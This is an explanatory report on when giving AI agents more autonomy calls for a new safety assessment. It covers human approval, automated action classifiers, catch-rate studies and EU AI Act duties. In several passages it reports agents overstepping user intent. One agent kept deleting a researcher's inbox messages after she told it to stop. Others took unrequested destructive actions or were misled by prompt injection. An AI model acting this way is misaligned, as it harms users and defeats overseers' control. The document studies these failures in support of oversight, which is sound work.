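# Reassessing safety when AI agents are given more autonomy

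## What is an increase in autonomy, and why would it call for a new safety assessment?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, editing files or making payments. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) notes that most production systems contain points where a person can inspect a proposed action and approve, reject or correct it.

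An agent's autonomy is how much it does without a person deciding, approving or watching. A safety assessment uses testing and reasoning to judge whether a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an agent, that judgement usually covers the people who oversee it as well as the software. If a company later removes some of those people, it has to decide whether the judgement is still valid. EU law, AI developers' safety policies and the rules for cars, trains and aircraft are all relevant to that decision.

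### The refund agent and the dimensions of autonomy

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI customer-service agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a complaint, looks up the order and proposes a refund of up to €100. A clerk approves or rejects each proposal, and the payment system refunds the customer's card only after she approves. The agent runs during office hours, while the clerk is at her desk. The retailer tests this arrangement, finds it acceptable and puts it into service.

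Over the next year, the retailer makes four changes. It stops requiring the clerk's approval, raises the limit to €1,000, and gives the agent access to customers' bank details so that a refund can go to an account when a card has expired. Then it lets the agent run overnight, when the office is empty. The AI model stays the same.

These changes affect three dimensions of autonomy: approval, permissions and unattended duration. If the retailer also let the agent handle cancellations and damage claims, it would expand a fourth dimension, the scope of tasks. Running twenty copies of the agent under one clerk would increase a fifth, the number of agents per supervisor.

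| Dimension | As first assessed | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The clerk consents to every refund | The agent pays without consent |
| Permissions | Up to €100, to the original card | Up to €1,000, to a card or bank account |
| Unattended duration | None | 14 hours a night |
| Scope of tasks | Refunds | Refunds, cancellations and damage claims |
| Agents per supervisor | One | Twenty |

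At an approval step, the agent must wait for a person's consent before acting. Removing this step doesn't necessarily remove all oversight. Zhou and colleagues describe two common alternatives: a person reviews results after the agent has acted, or the agent runs alone until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, makes it halt and ask. Under the first, a clerk at the retailer would check the previous day's refunds each morning. She could still find the errors, but only after the money had been paid out.

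Permissions are the tools, data, accounts and spending limits an agent may use. Expanding them increases autonomy only if the agent can use them without case-by-case approval. While the clerk still approves every refund, a higher limit makes her mistakes more expensive but gives the agent no more independence. Once she is no longer there, the higher limit lets the agent issue larger refunds on its own.

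An agent runs unattended when no person is watching it or available to step in at once. The longer it runs this way, the longer an error can repeat. Giving each supervisor more agents has a similar effect, even in office hours, because a supervisor who is attending to one agent has less attention for the others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the human role changes as autonomy increases, from making the decisions, to approving or blocking one class of actions, to overseeing a whole fleet of agents with a kill switch.

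### Autonomy and capability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a design decision. Capability is what an agent is able to do. The two are easy to confuse because more capable models tend to get more freedom, but a company can change either while the other stays fixed. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that can only use a calculator is highly autonomous because it runs continuously in the background with nobody supervising it.

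A group at ExxonMobil bases its internal approvals on the distinction between what an agent can do and what it is permitted to do. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) first rate an agent's capability on a five-level scale, which sets a ceiling on its autonomy. They then look for a level at or below that ceiling whose risk the organisation accepts. Two of their agents run one level below their ceilings. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It can run the whole job from a stated goal, but a supervisor approves its consequential actions because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data downstream. The second helps engineers in oil-field operations and gives advice only, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

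Moving an agent up a level can take very little work. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes an experiment with a supply-chain system in which only a few lines of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, changed between levels. At the lowest level, the agent was instructed not to carry out its own suggestions without approval, and at the highest, it was instructed to operate fully independently.

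This change matters for assessment because capability tests will not detect it. The retailer could rerun every benchmark on its refund agent the day after the clerk leaves and get the same scores as before.

### Five levels, and their limits

Feng and colleagues sort agents by the role left to the user. At level 1 the user is an operator, who does the planning and asks the agent for help. For example, the clerk works through a complaint herself and asks the agent to summarise the order history. At level 2 she is a collaborator, who divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any moment. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for her preferences and direction, and she may have no way to take control directly. At level 4 she is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear alone, such as a missing password or a consequential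 action that needs her approval. At level 5 she is an observer, who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The refund agent starts close to level 4. Safin and Balta (2026) adapt the scale for public administration in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, and they say that removing a fixed checkpoint moves an agent towards level 5 at that step. The retailer's first change is therefore a clear increase in autonomy on this scale.

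The other three do not affect the agent's level. An agent that pays refunds on its own is at level 5 whether its limit is €100 or €1,000, whether or not it can read bank details, and whether it runs for ten minutes or all night. Other scales have the same problem. On the scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), removing the clerk moves the agent from acting only after human approval to acting alone within a bounded authority. Raising the refund limit then widens that authority but leaves the agent at the same level.

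Zheng and colleagues make the related criticism that the scale of five user roles has no method for assessing what an agent can do or for reasoning about the real-world consequences of assigning it a given level. As a remedy, Safin and Balta propose a second scale for what the agent can affect. It runs from a model that only reasons over text it has been given, through read-only access and changes that are easy to reverse, up to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. They treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. For example, a refund sent to the wrong bank account is just as hard to recover if a clerk approved it.

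Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so a level 4 agent whose approver is a second agent may run with no person involved, although its level suggests a human check. The same label can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, includes a scale on which a level 2 AI is a consultant that steps in only when a human calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the human is the consultant, at level 3, and the agent takes the lead.

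An autonomy level is useful shorthand for who does what, but it is too coarse to determine whether a system has changed enough to need a new safety assessment. A company that tracked only the level would miss most of the changes the retailer made.

### Safety cases, baselines and triggers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, Knight First Amendment Institute web edition) lists its parts as the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

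One claim in the retailer's safety case might be that errors are caught before money moves. The argument for it is that although the agent sometimes proposes a wrong refund, the clerk sees every proposal and rejects most of the wrong ones, and the payment system pays nothing until she approves. When the retailer removes the approval, the model makes as many mistakes as before, but the claim fails because the clerk no longer checks proposals and the payment system no longer waits for her.

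Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let *n* be the number of proposals a day, *e* the share that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong proposals that the clerk catches. The expected number of wrong payments a day is then

*n* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

With 200 proposals a day, an error rate of 3% and a clerk who catches 90% of errors, the agent makes 6 wrong proposals a day and the retailer pays out on an average of 0.6 of them. Without the clerk, *c* is zero and the retailer pays out on all 6. At the old limit of €100, removing the clerk raises the retailer's maximum expected loss from €60 to €600 a day. Raising the limit to €1,000 as well brings it to €6,000. Each change multiplies the maximum expected loss by ten, so together they multiply it by a hundred.

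The formula probably makes the new arrangement look safer than it is, because it is accurate only if the agent keeps receiving the same complaints. A customer who finds wording that gets an undeserved refund can reuse it, and at night can keep doing so until morning. Attackers can also hide instructions in the material an agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection. Anthropic points out that the more tools an agent can use, the more an attacker can do after gaining access, so letting the agent handle bank details is a larger change than their everyday purpose suggests.

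More autonomy also changes the kind of failure. Zheng and colleagues observe that when an agent only advises, its errors can degrade a person's decisions, but when it can act, its errors become actions. Unchecked advice can still be expensive. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a discount afterwards. No such policy existed and the airline refused his claim, but in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. Because the chatbot could only talk, the airline had the chance to refuse the claim before any money was sent. An agent that could make payments without a clerk's approval would have sent the money during the conversation.

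The clerk may not be catching many errors. If she approves everything unread, *c* is already near zero and removing her adds almost no risk. But the old assessment would still be unsound, because its claim that she catches errors would have been false from the start. How much approvals help has to be measured.

Some of the earlier work can still be used. Under Zheng and colleagues' scheme, a company can move an agent between permitted levels without reassessing its capability, but it must decide again whether the risk is acceptable. The retailer's records need more careful handling, because a year with few wrong refunds is evidence about the agent and the clerk together. The log of proposals the clerk rejected is better evidence about the agent alone, though it contains only the errors she noticed.

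To see what has changed, a company needs a baseline, meaning the configuration and conditions of use that the assessors last examined. The baseline should include at least the four components into which Anthropic divides an agent: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates), the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. The refund agent's baseline would also have to include the hours of operation, who is on duty and how many agents that person watches, since the safety case relied on all three.

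A reassessment trigger is a defined change or event after which the earlier assessment is no longer enough. For the retailer, sensible triggers would be any payment without a clerk's consent, any limit above €100 and any hour with no clerk on duty. Feng and colleagues include a trigger in their proposed autonomy certificates, which a change of tools or environment can invalidate.

Not every increase in autonomy needs to trigger a reassessment. Safin and Balta describe an agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It is highly autonomous, but it cannot alter any official record, so a safety case for it would hardly depend on anyone approving its steps. The reason to reassess is strongest when the change removes something the safety case relied on.

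### Four sources of an increase

The retailer deliberately gave its agent more autonomy, but autonomy can also increase in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with its products, concludes that the model, its user and the product built around it together determine how independently an agent actually works. The developer that builds the agent and the deployer that puts it to use often both shape the product, so an increase in autonomy can come from four sources: the model, the user, the developer and the deployer.

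The developer decides which levels of autonomy are available and which is the default. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting. If a new release made acting without approval the default, many agents would become more autonomous at once.

The deployer, here the retailer, sets limits, connects tools and decides who is on duty. Zhou and colleagues describe layers of settings for the organisation, the project and the user, so the same agent can run under different rules without any change to the model.

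Individual users often have more influence over an agent's autonomy than either company might expect. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) compared how much autonomy programmers said they gave to coding agents across 11 kinds of work. In one of its models, differences between programmers accounted for 29% of the variation and differences between kinds of work for 2%. Most of the variation came from neither source, and the data are self-reported. If clerks are like programmers in this respect, two clerks using the same refund agent under the same company policy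 may give it quite different levels of autonomy.

The fourth source of increased autonomy is the model itself. An agent's autonomy is limited partly by how often it stops to ask questions, and Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A new model that asked less often would act alone for longer under the same settings. The retailer's log of configuration changes would record the new version number but not the drop in questions.

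## How much safety does human approval provide?

The refund example assumed that the clerk catches 90% of wrong proposals. Real approvers may catch far fewer. The best-known measurement concerns permission prompts, the approval steps in Claude Code.

### The planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

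The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a model called a classifier allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

People also got worse at blocking dangerous commands as a session went on. They blocked about 17% early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

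Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Keeping the testers as a second check behind auto mode would have blocked only six more commands (943 instead of 937), so approvers this inattentive add very little safety, even as a backup.

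Figures from ordinary use support the same conclusion, although they are weaker evidence. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. When Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. The gap suggests that people push back more when they can easily judge the question, but it is not a pure measure of attention, since a user can also reject a plan simply because she wants something else.

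Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an unrequested action at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

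This second comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or safer tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share would fall without any gain in safety.

### How far the result carries

The experiment has limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets its agent work longer without interruption. The testers had no code of their own to protect. Each saw one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether people become more careful after a mistake has harmed them.

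The planted command may also have been an easy case for the classifier, because it had nothing to do with the tester's task and part of the classifier's job is to compare each action with what the user asked for. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a set of code changes, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. The same post acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

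Two outside firms ran other tests for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the classifier in response, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, because even without the extra safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

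In his blog commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He points out that auto mode still let 11% of the planted commands through, and he asks for more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results.

Human approvers look better in the closest independent comparison. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants whose approval was required for every action blocked 59.6% of these.

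In a second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the others to the participant. This group blocked 53.9%. The model had sent all seven excessive actions to the participants, so a person had approved every one that went ahead. When an automated check passes hard cases to a human, safety in those cases depends on the human's answer.

Several differences may explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions Yan's participants supervised were excessive, while Anthropic's testers had only one planted command to catch per session. Yan's participants also answered at most 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language. Human approval has no single catch rate, so a company can't assume either figure applies to it without checking how closely the study resembles its own working conditions.

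### Why approvers miss things

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces instead of looking for independent evidence. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from repeatedly answering similar requests. Research on both is much older than AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation". She argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. Later studies found that people monitor a system less when it is reliable.

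Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the basic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking approvers whether they are checking properly is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they catch defects.

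Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The order of the tasks may also have mattered. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and across the whole experiment detection was about the same before and after a visible failure, so the finding is tentative. If it holds up, people approving a more reliable agent's work will tend to be less watchful, because they see fewer failures to remind them that it can be wrong.

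Approvers often see too little to judge what an action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Of the 105, 80 involved a user who had allowed all actions without prompts, and 31 involved a prompt that didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

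Even a clear prompt can mislead if it shows one action at a time. An agent might first copy customer records into a working folder and later share that folder with a supplier. Each action looks acceptable, but together they disclose the records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a display that shows the combined effect of a pending action and the earlier ones. Reviewers understood more and decided faster with this display than with a log containing the same evidence. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, but the sample was too small to be certain of that difference.

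Approval can probably be made better than it was in Anthropic's experiment, but the remedies are unproven. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand et al., 2026) reviewed warnings and prompts that make users justify a decision before accepting an AI's suggestion, and concluded that nobody has adequately validated either for coding agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the consequences of the action. It advises designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

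### Automated checks become the default

Instead of trying to repair the approval step, Anthropic and OpenAI have each built an automated replacement for much of it.

Auto mode began as an option. In March, Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that it was available on Team plans if an administrator agreed. On 7 August, Anthropic published the study and announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans a week later. *PSA* (Hall, 2026) confirmed on 14 August that the change had taken effect. Users who had already chosen another default might get a prompt asking whether to switch. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud platforms still had to opt in, although Anthropic planned to change their default too. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*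 (2026), a later release made auto mode the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code.

In auto mode, the classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeats this advice.

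On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It said the findings from Claude Code had helped it strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the published data applied only to Claude Code. Auto mode's check also replaces the user's approval when a Claude app reorganises a shared drive or answers email, but the 89% figure doesn't measure how often the check catches mistakes in that kind of work.

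OpenAI had introduced a similar setting, Auto-review, in April for its programming agent, Codex. Codex does most of its work inside a sandbox, an area with limited access to files and the network, and needs approval to act outside it. Auto-review gives that decision to a second agent. According to OpenAI's product documentation (*Auto-review*), the setting changes only the reviewer, not the sandbox or its limits.

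*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. With manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7, and Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of the 7 cases, leaving only three for a person to answer. The paper's overall estimate is a roughly 200-fold reduction in stops.

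Auto-review allowed 99.1% of a sample of requests from OpenAI's own use that people had approved, so it seldom interferes with approved work. This figure is poor evidence of safety, because people may have approved some of those requests without reading them. On synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions, close to auto mode's 89% on the planted commands. It also caught 99.3% of prompt-injection cases in three categories of attack. When more categories were included, it caught 90.2%, and the authors considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

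These tests didn't have people review the same cases, so they can't establish whether the check does better than the person it replaces. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Testers misled it, and it is not designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Counting attempts as well as catches

A better catch rate reduces harm only if the number of dangerous attempts doesn't grow enough to offset it. In the refund formula, *n* × *e* × (1 − *c*), replacing the approver changes the catch rate, *c*, but more autonomy can also increase the number of proposals, *n*, and the error rate, *e*.

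Anthropic's testers missed 910 of the planted commands and auto mode missed 116. The two arrangements let through the same number of dangerous actions when the number of attempts under auto mode has grown by a factor of

(1 − *c*<sub>people</sub>) ÷ (1 − *c*<sub>check</sub>) = 910 ÷ 116 ≈ 7.8

Below 7.8 times as many attempts, auto mode lets fewer dangerous actions through. Above it, the gain is gone.

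This break-even point depends heavily on how good the people were at catching problems. The table below combines catch rates from studies that used different kinds of action, so it shows only roughly how much the break-even point can vary.

| Share of dangerous actions people catch | Break-even if the check misses 11% | Break-even if the check misses 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts) | 8.6 | 5.6 |
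| 13.6% (all of Anthropic's testers) | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| 59.6% (Yan's participants) | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 90% (invented figure for the refund clerk) | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The break-even point in the bottom row is below one, so replacing such a careful approver with this check would increase harm even if the agent did no more work than before.

Whether dangerous attempts could grow eightfold depends on how people use auto mode. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes that programmers submit for merging. If dangerous attempts also rose by 25%, auto mode would still let through 84% fewer of them than Anthropic's testers did.

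But suppose a programmer who used to supervise one agent for eight hours a day now runs three agents around the clock, which is nine times as many agent-hours. If each agent makes as many dangerous attempts per hour as before, about 15% more attempts get through each day, despite the better check. The programmer also gets nine times as much work done, so the risk per hour of work has fallen. For a customer whose data the agents can reach, the total risk matters more.

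The comparison of flagged sessions is somewhat reassuring because it measures harm per session, which includes any extra attempts in a longer session. But it doesn't account for people running more sessions, so a reassessment has to measure the volume of work after the change as well as the catch rate, and repeat the measurement if the volume keeps growing.

A single classifier can also make the same mistake in many sessions at once. If it reliably misjudges one kind of command, it will do so whenever that command appears, whereas one inattentive user's mistake doesn't make another user more likely to repeat it. The average catch rate doesn't measure this risk.

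### Can a weak approval step go without a new assessment?

If approvers catch only one dangerous command in seven, a company might argue that removing them doesn't call for a new safety assessment, because the old safeguard barely worked and an assessment would keep users on the worse arrangement for longer. Many Claude Code users had given their agents broad standing permissions, so the approval step was already partly gone for them.

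The argument has some force when a tested check replaces the approver, but less when nothing does. Without any approver, all 1,053 planted commands would have gone through instead of 910, about 16% more at the same volume. The volume would probably rise too, because waiting for a person slows an agent down. Even if the refund clerk reads nothing, the agent can pay out only as many refunds as she has time to click on, and none at night. Removing her lifts that limit, which a catch rate doesn't measure.

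An approval step also gives someone a regular chance to stop the whole task. A programmer who approves each command without much thought may still notice that the agent has spent an hour on the wrong problem. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers oversee agents from configuration and planning through verification, so permission prompts are only one part of oversight. Fewer prompts might leave people more attention for the other parts, but might also mean that nobody looks at the agent until it has finished.

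A stop command has to work, too. Yan describes how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking and continued after she told it to stop. An approval step enforced by the software would have held each deletion until she consented.

Accountability is a weaker reason to keep approval. A record of approval identifies who is responsible, but it doesn't show that the person made a judgement. In a third group in Yan's study, participants wrote their own rules for what the assistant could do, and mostly chose to have it ask them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in that group, participants had explicitly approved 133. If a prompt shows only a raw command, the person held responsible may have had no realistic way of knowing what she was agreeing to.

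The case for removing weak approval also depends on whether a company has tested what would replace it. Anthropic could claim that auto mode was safer than its users' approvals because it had spent months measuring both. A company that knows only that its approvers are inattentive doesn't yet know whether the replacement is better, or how much more the agent will do once nobody has to approve its actions. If the retailer plants some wrong refunds among those the clerk reviews, and she approves nearly all the wrong ones, it has good reason to replace her. But it still needs to test the replacement on the same refunds, limit daily payments and make sure that someone can halt the agent at night.

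## What does EU law require when human oversight is loosened?

Under the EU's AI Act, the retailer could probably remove its refund clerk without a new safety assessment. The Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems, and whether a system counts as high-risk depends more on what a company uses it for than on how autonomous it is. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into nine categories by what they do and which laws therefore apply. In this scheme, a customer-service agent that processes refunds has to comply with data protection law and transparency duties, such as telling customers that they are dealing with an AI. It becomes high-risk only if the company uses it in decisions about credit or insurance.

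Suppose the same retailer also buys an AI system that ranks job applicants and proposes which to reject. A recruiter reviews each proposed rejection before it goes out. Recruitment is one of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. If the retailer loosens the recruiter's review, several of the Act's duties are relevant.

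Under the Act, the vendor is the provider because it develops the system and markets it under its own name. The retailer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority.

### New dates, and a gap for older systems

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the amendments left the core requirements unchanged.

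A high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date falls under the AI Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The recitals of the amending regulation apply this test to each type and model, so a vendor can keep selling an unchanged product after that date.

Suppose the retailer's system is a model that was already on sale in 2026, and the retailer stops reviewing rejections in 2028. The high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply, because the retailer has changed its own practice but not the system's design. But for systems intended for use by public authorities, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give 2 August 2030 as the final date to comply, whether or not the design has changed.

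### What the provider designs and the deployer must do

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, stay aware of automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and must describe them in the instructions for use.

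Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The law can waive this requirement in areas such as policing and border control. For most other uses, the provider largely decides what kind of oversight is adequate. One recruitment system might need a review of every rejection, while another might need only a weekly check of a sample.

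Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the instructions and to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff, so the retailer can choose which recruiters review rejections and when. But if the instructions call for a review, the retailer can't remove it.

The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the system's use.

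### When a change calls for a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. That assessment is the baseline for judging later changes.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose that the provider assessed. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows the definition unchanged from the 2024 original.

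A system's "intended purpose" is the use that its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use" in the provider's instructions and sales materials. Two companies could therefore use the same system to screen applicants, but only one of them for its intended purpose.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies the system and the system remains high-risk, or if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The deployer then takes on the provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation. The original provider must supply information and reasonable technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

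Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the modified system stays with the same deployer. This may be less demanding than it sounds. Providers of recruitment systems carry out the assessment themselves, since biometric systems are currently the only Annex III use that can involve an outside assessment body. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a June paper from a Brussels think tank on regulation, also cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which doesn't require repeating tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect.

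Article 27 adds a separate duty for public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Before first using most Annex III systems, they must assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe how they will carry out human oversight. If that description goes out of date, they must update it.

Article 27 requires the deployers it covers to revisit the risks when they loosen oversight, even if the system has not been substantially modified. A town council that stopped reviewing its recruitment system's rejections would have to update its assessment, but a private retailer using the same system would not, because Article 27 doesn't cover ordinary private employers. The council would have to update the information in its assessment, but the Act does not say it must test how the system performs without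 the review.

### Three changes to a recruitment system

The table applies these rules to three changes. Its answers are interpretations of the text, because the high-risk rules don't yet apply and have no case law.

| Change | Breach of instructions? | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter stops reviewing rejections | Yes, if the instructions require review | Unclear, but probably not if only the practice changes |
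| The retailer moves a threshold in the vendor's interface | No, if the instructions allow the new value | Unclear, but probably not within the range the vendor assessed |
| The vendor adds tool use | No | Probably, unless the first assessment planned for it |

If the instructions tell deployers to have a person review every proposed rejection, the retailer breaches Article 26 when its recruiter stops doing so. It is harder to say whether the retailer has also made a substantial modification.

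CERRE's paper supports the view that it might have. It proposes that the Commission sort the changes that may affect compliance into four layers:

- the AI model, for example fine-tuning on different data
- the surrounding system, for example new tools or revised system prompts
- safeguards, for example different filters or safety thresholds
- organisation and accountability, including changes to human oversight arrangements.

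The definition of intended purpose and the Blue Guide both give this view some further support. The definition includes the conditions of use, and review by a recruiter could count as one of them. In CERRE's summary of the Blue Guide, a modification is substantial if the product needs extra safeguards because it has become more dangerous, has become dangerous in a new way or no longer matches what the first risk assessment covered. Removing the only person who catches wrongful rejections plausibly meets that test.

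But Article 3(23) refers to a change to an AI system, and the retailer's software hasn't changed. A recruiter could still override any rejection, so the design still meets Article 14. The Act also has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose that a provider should expect. And if every departure from the instructions were a substantial modification, careless deployers would keep becoming providers and have to produce technical documentation for software they didn't build. When only the practice changes, it seems better to treat the change as a breach but not a modification.

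If the retailer installed a script that confirmed every rejection as soon as the system proposed it, the retailer would be changing how the system works as well as how its staff behave. That change could well be both a breach and a substantial modification.

The classification matters for safety because a substantial modification would require someone to assess the system as it runs without the review, whereas a breach only requires the retailer to restore the review. To drop the review lawfully, the retailer would have to ask the vendor for different instructions, and the vendor would have to decide whether its assessment still held.

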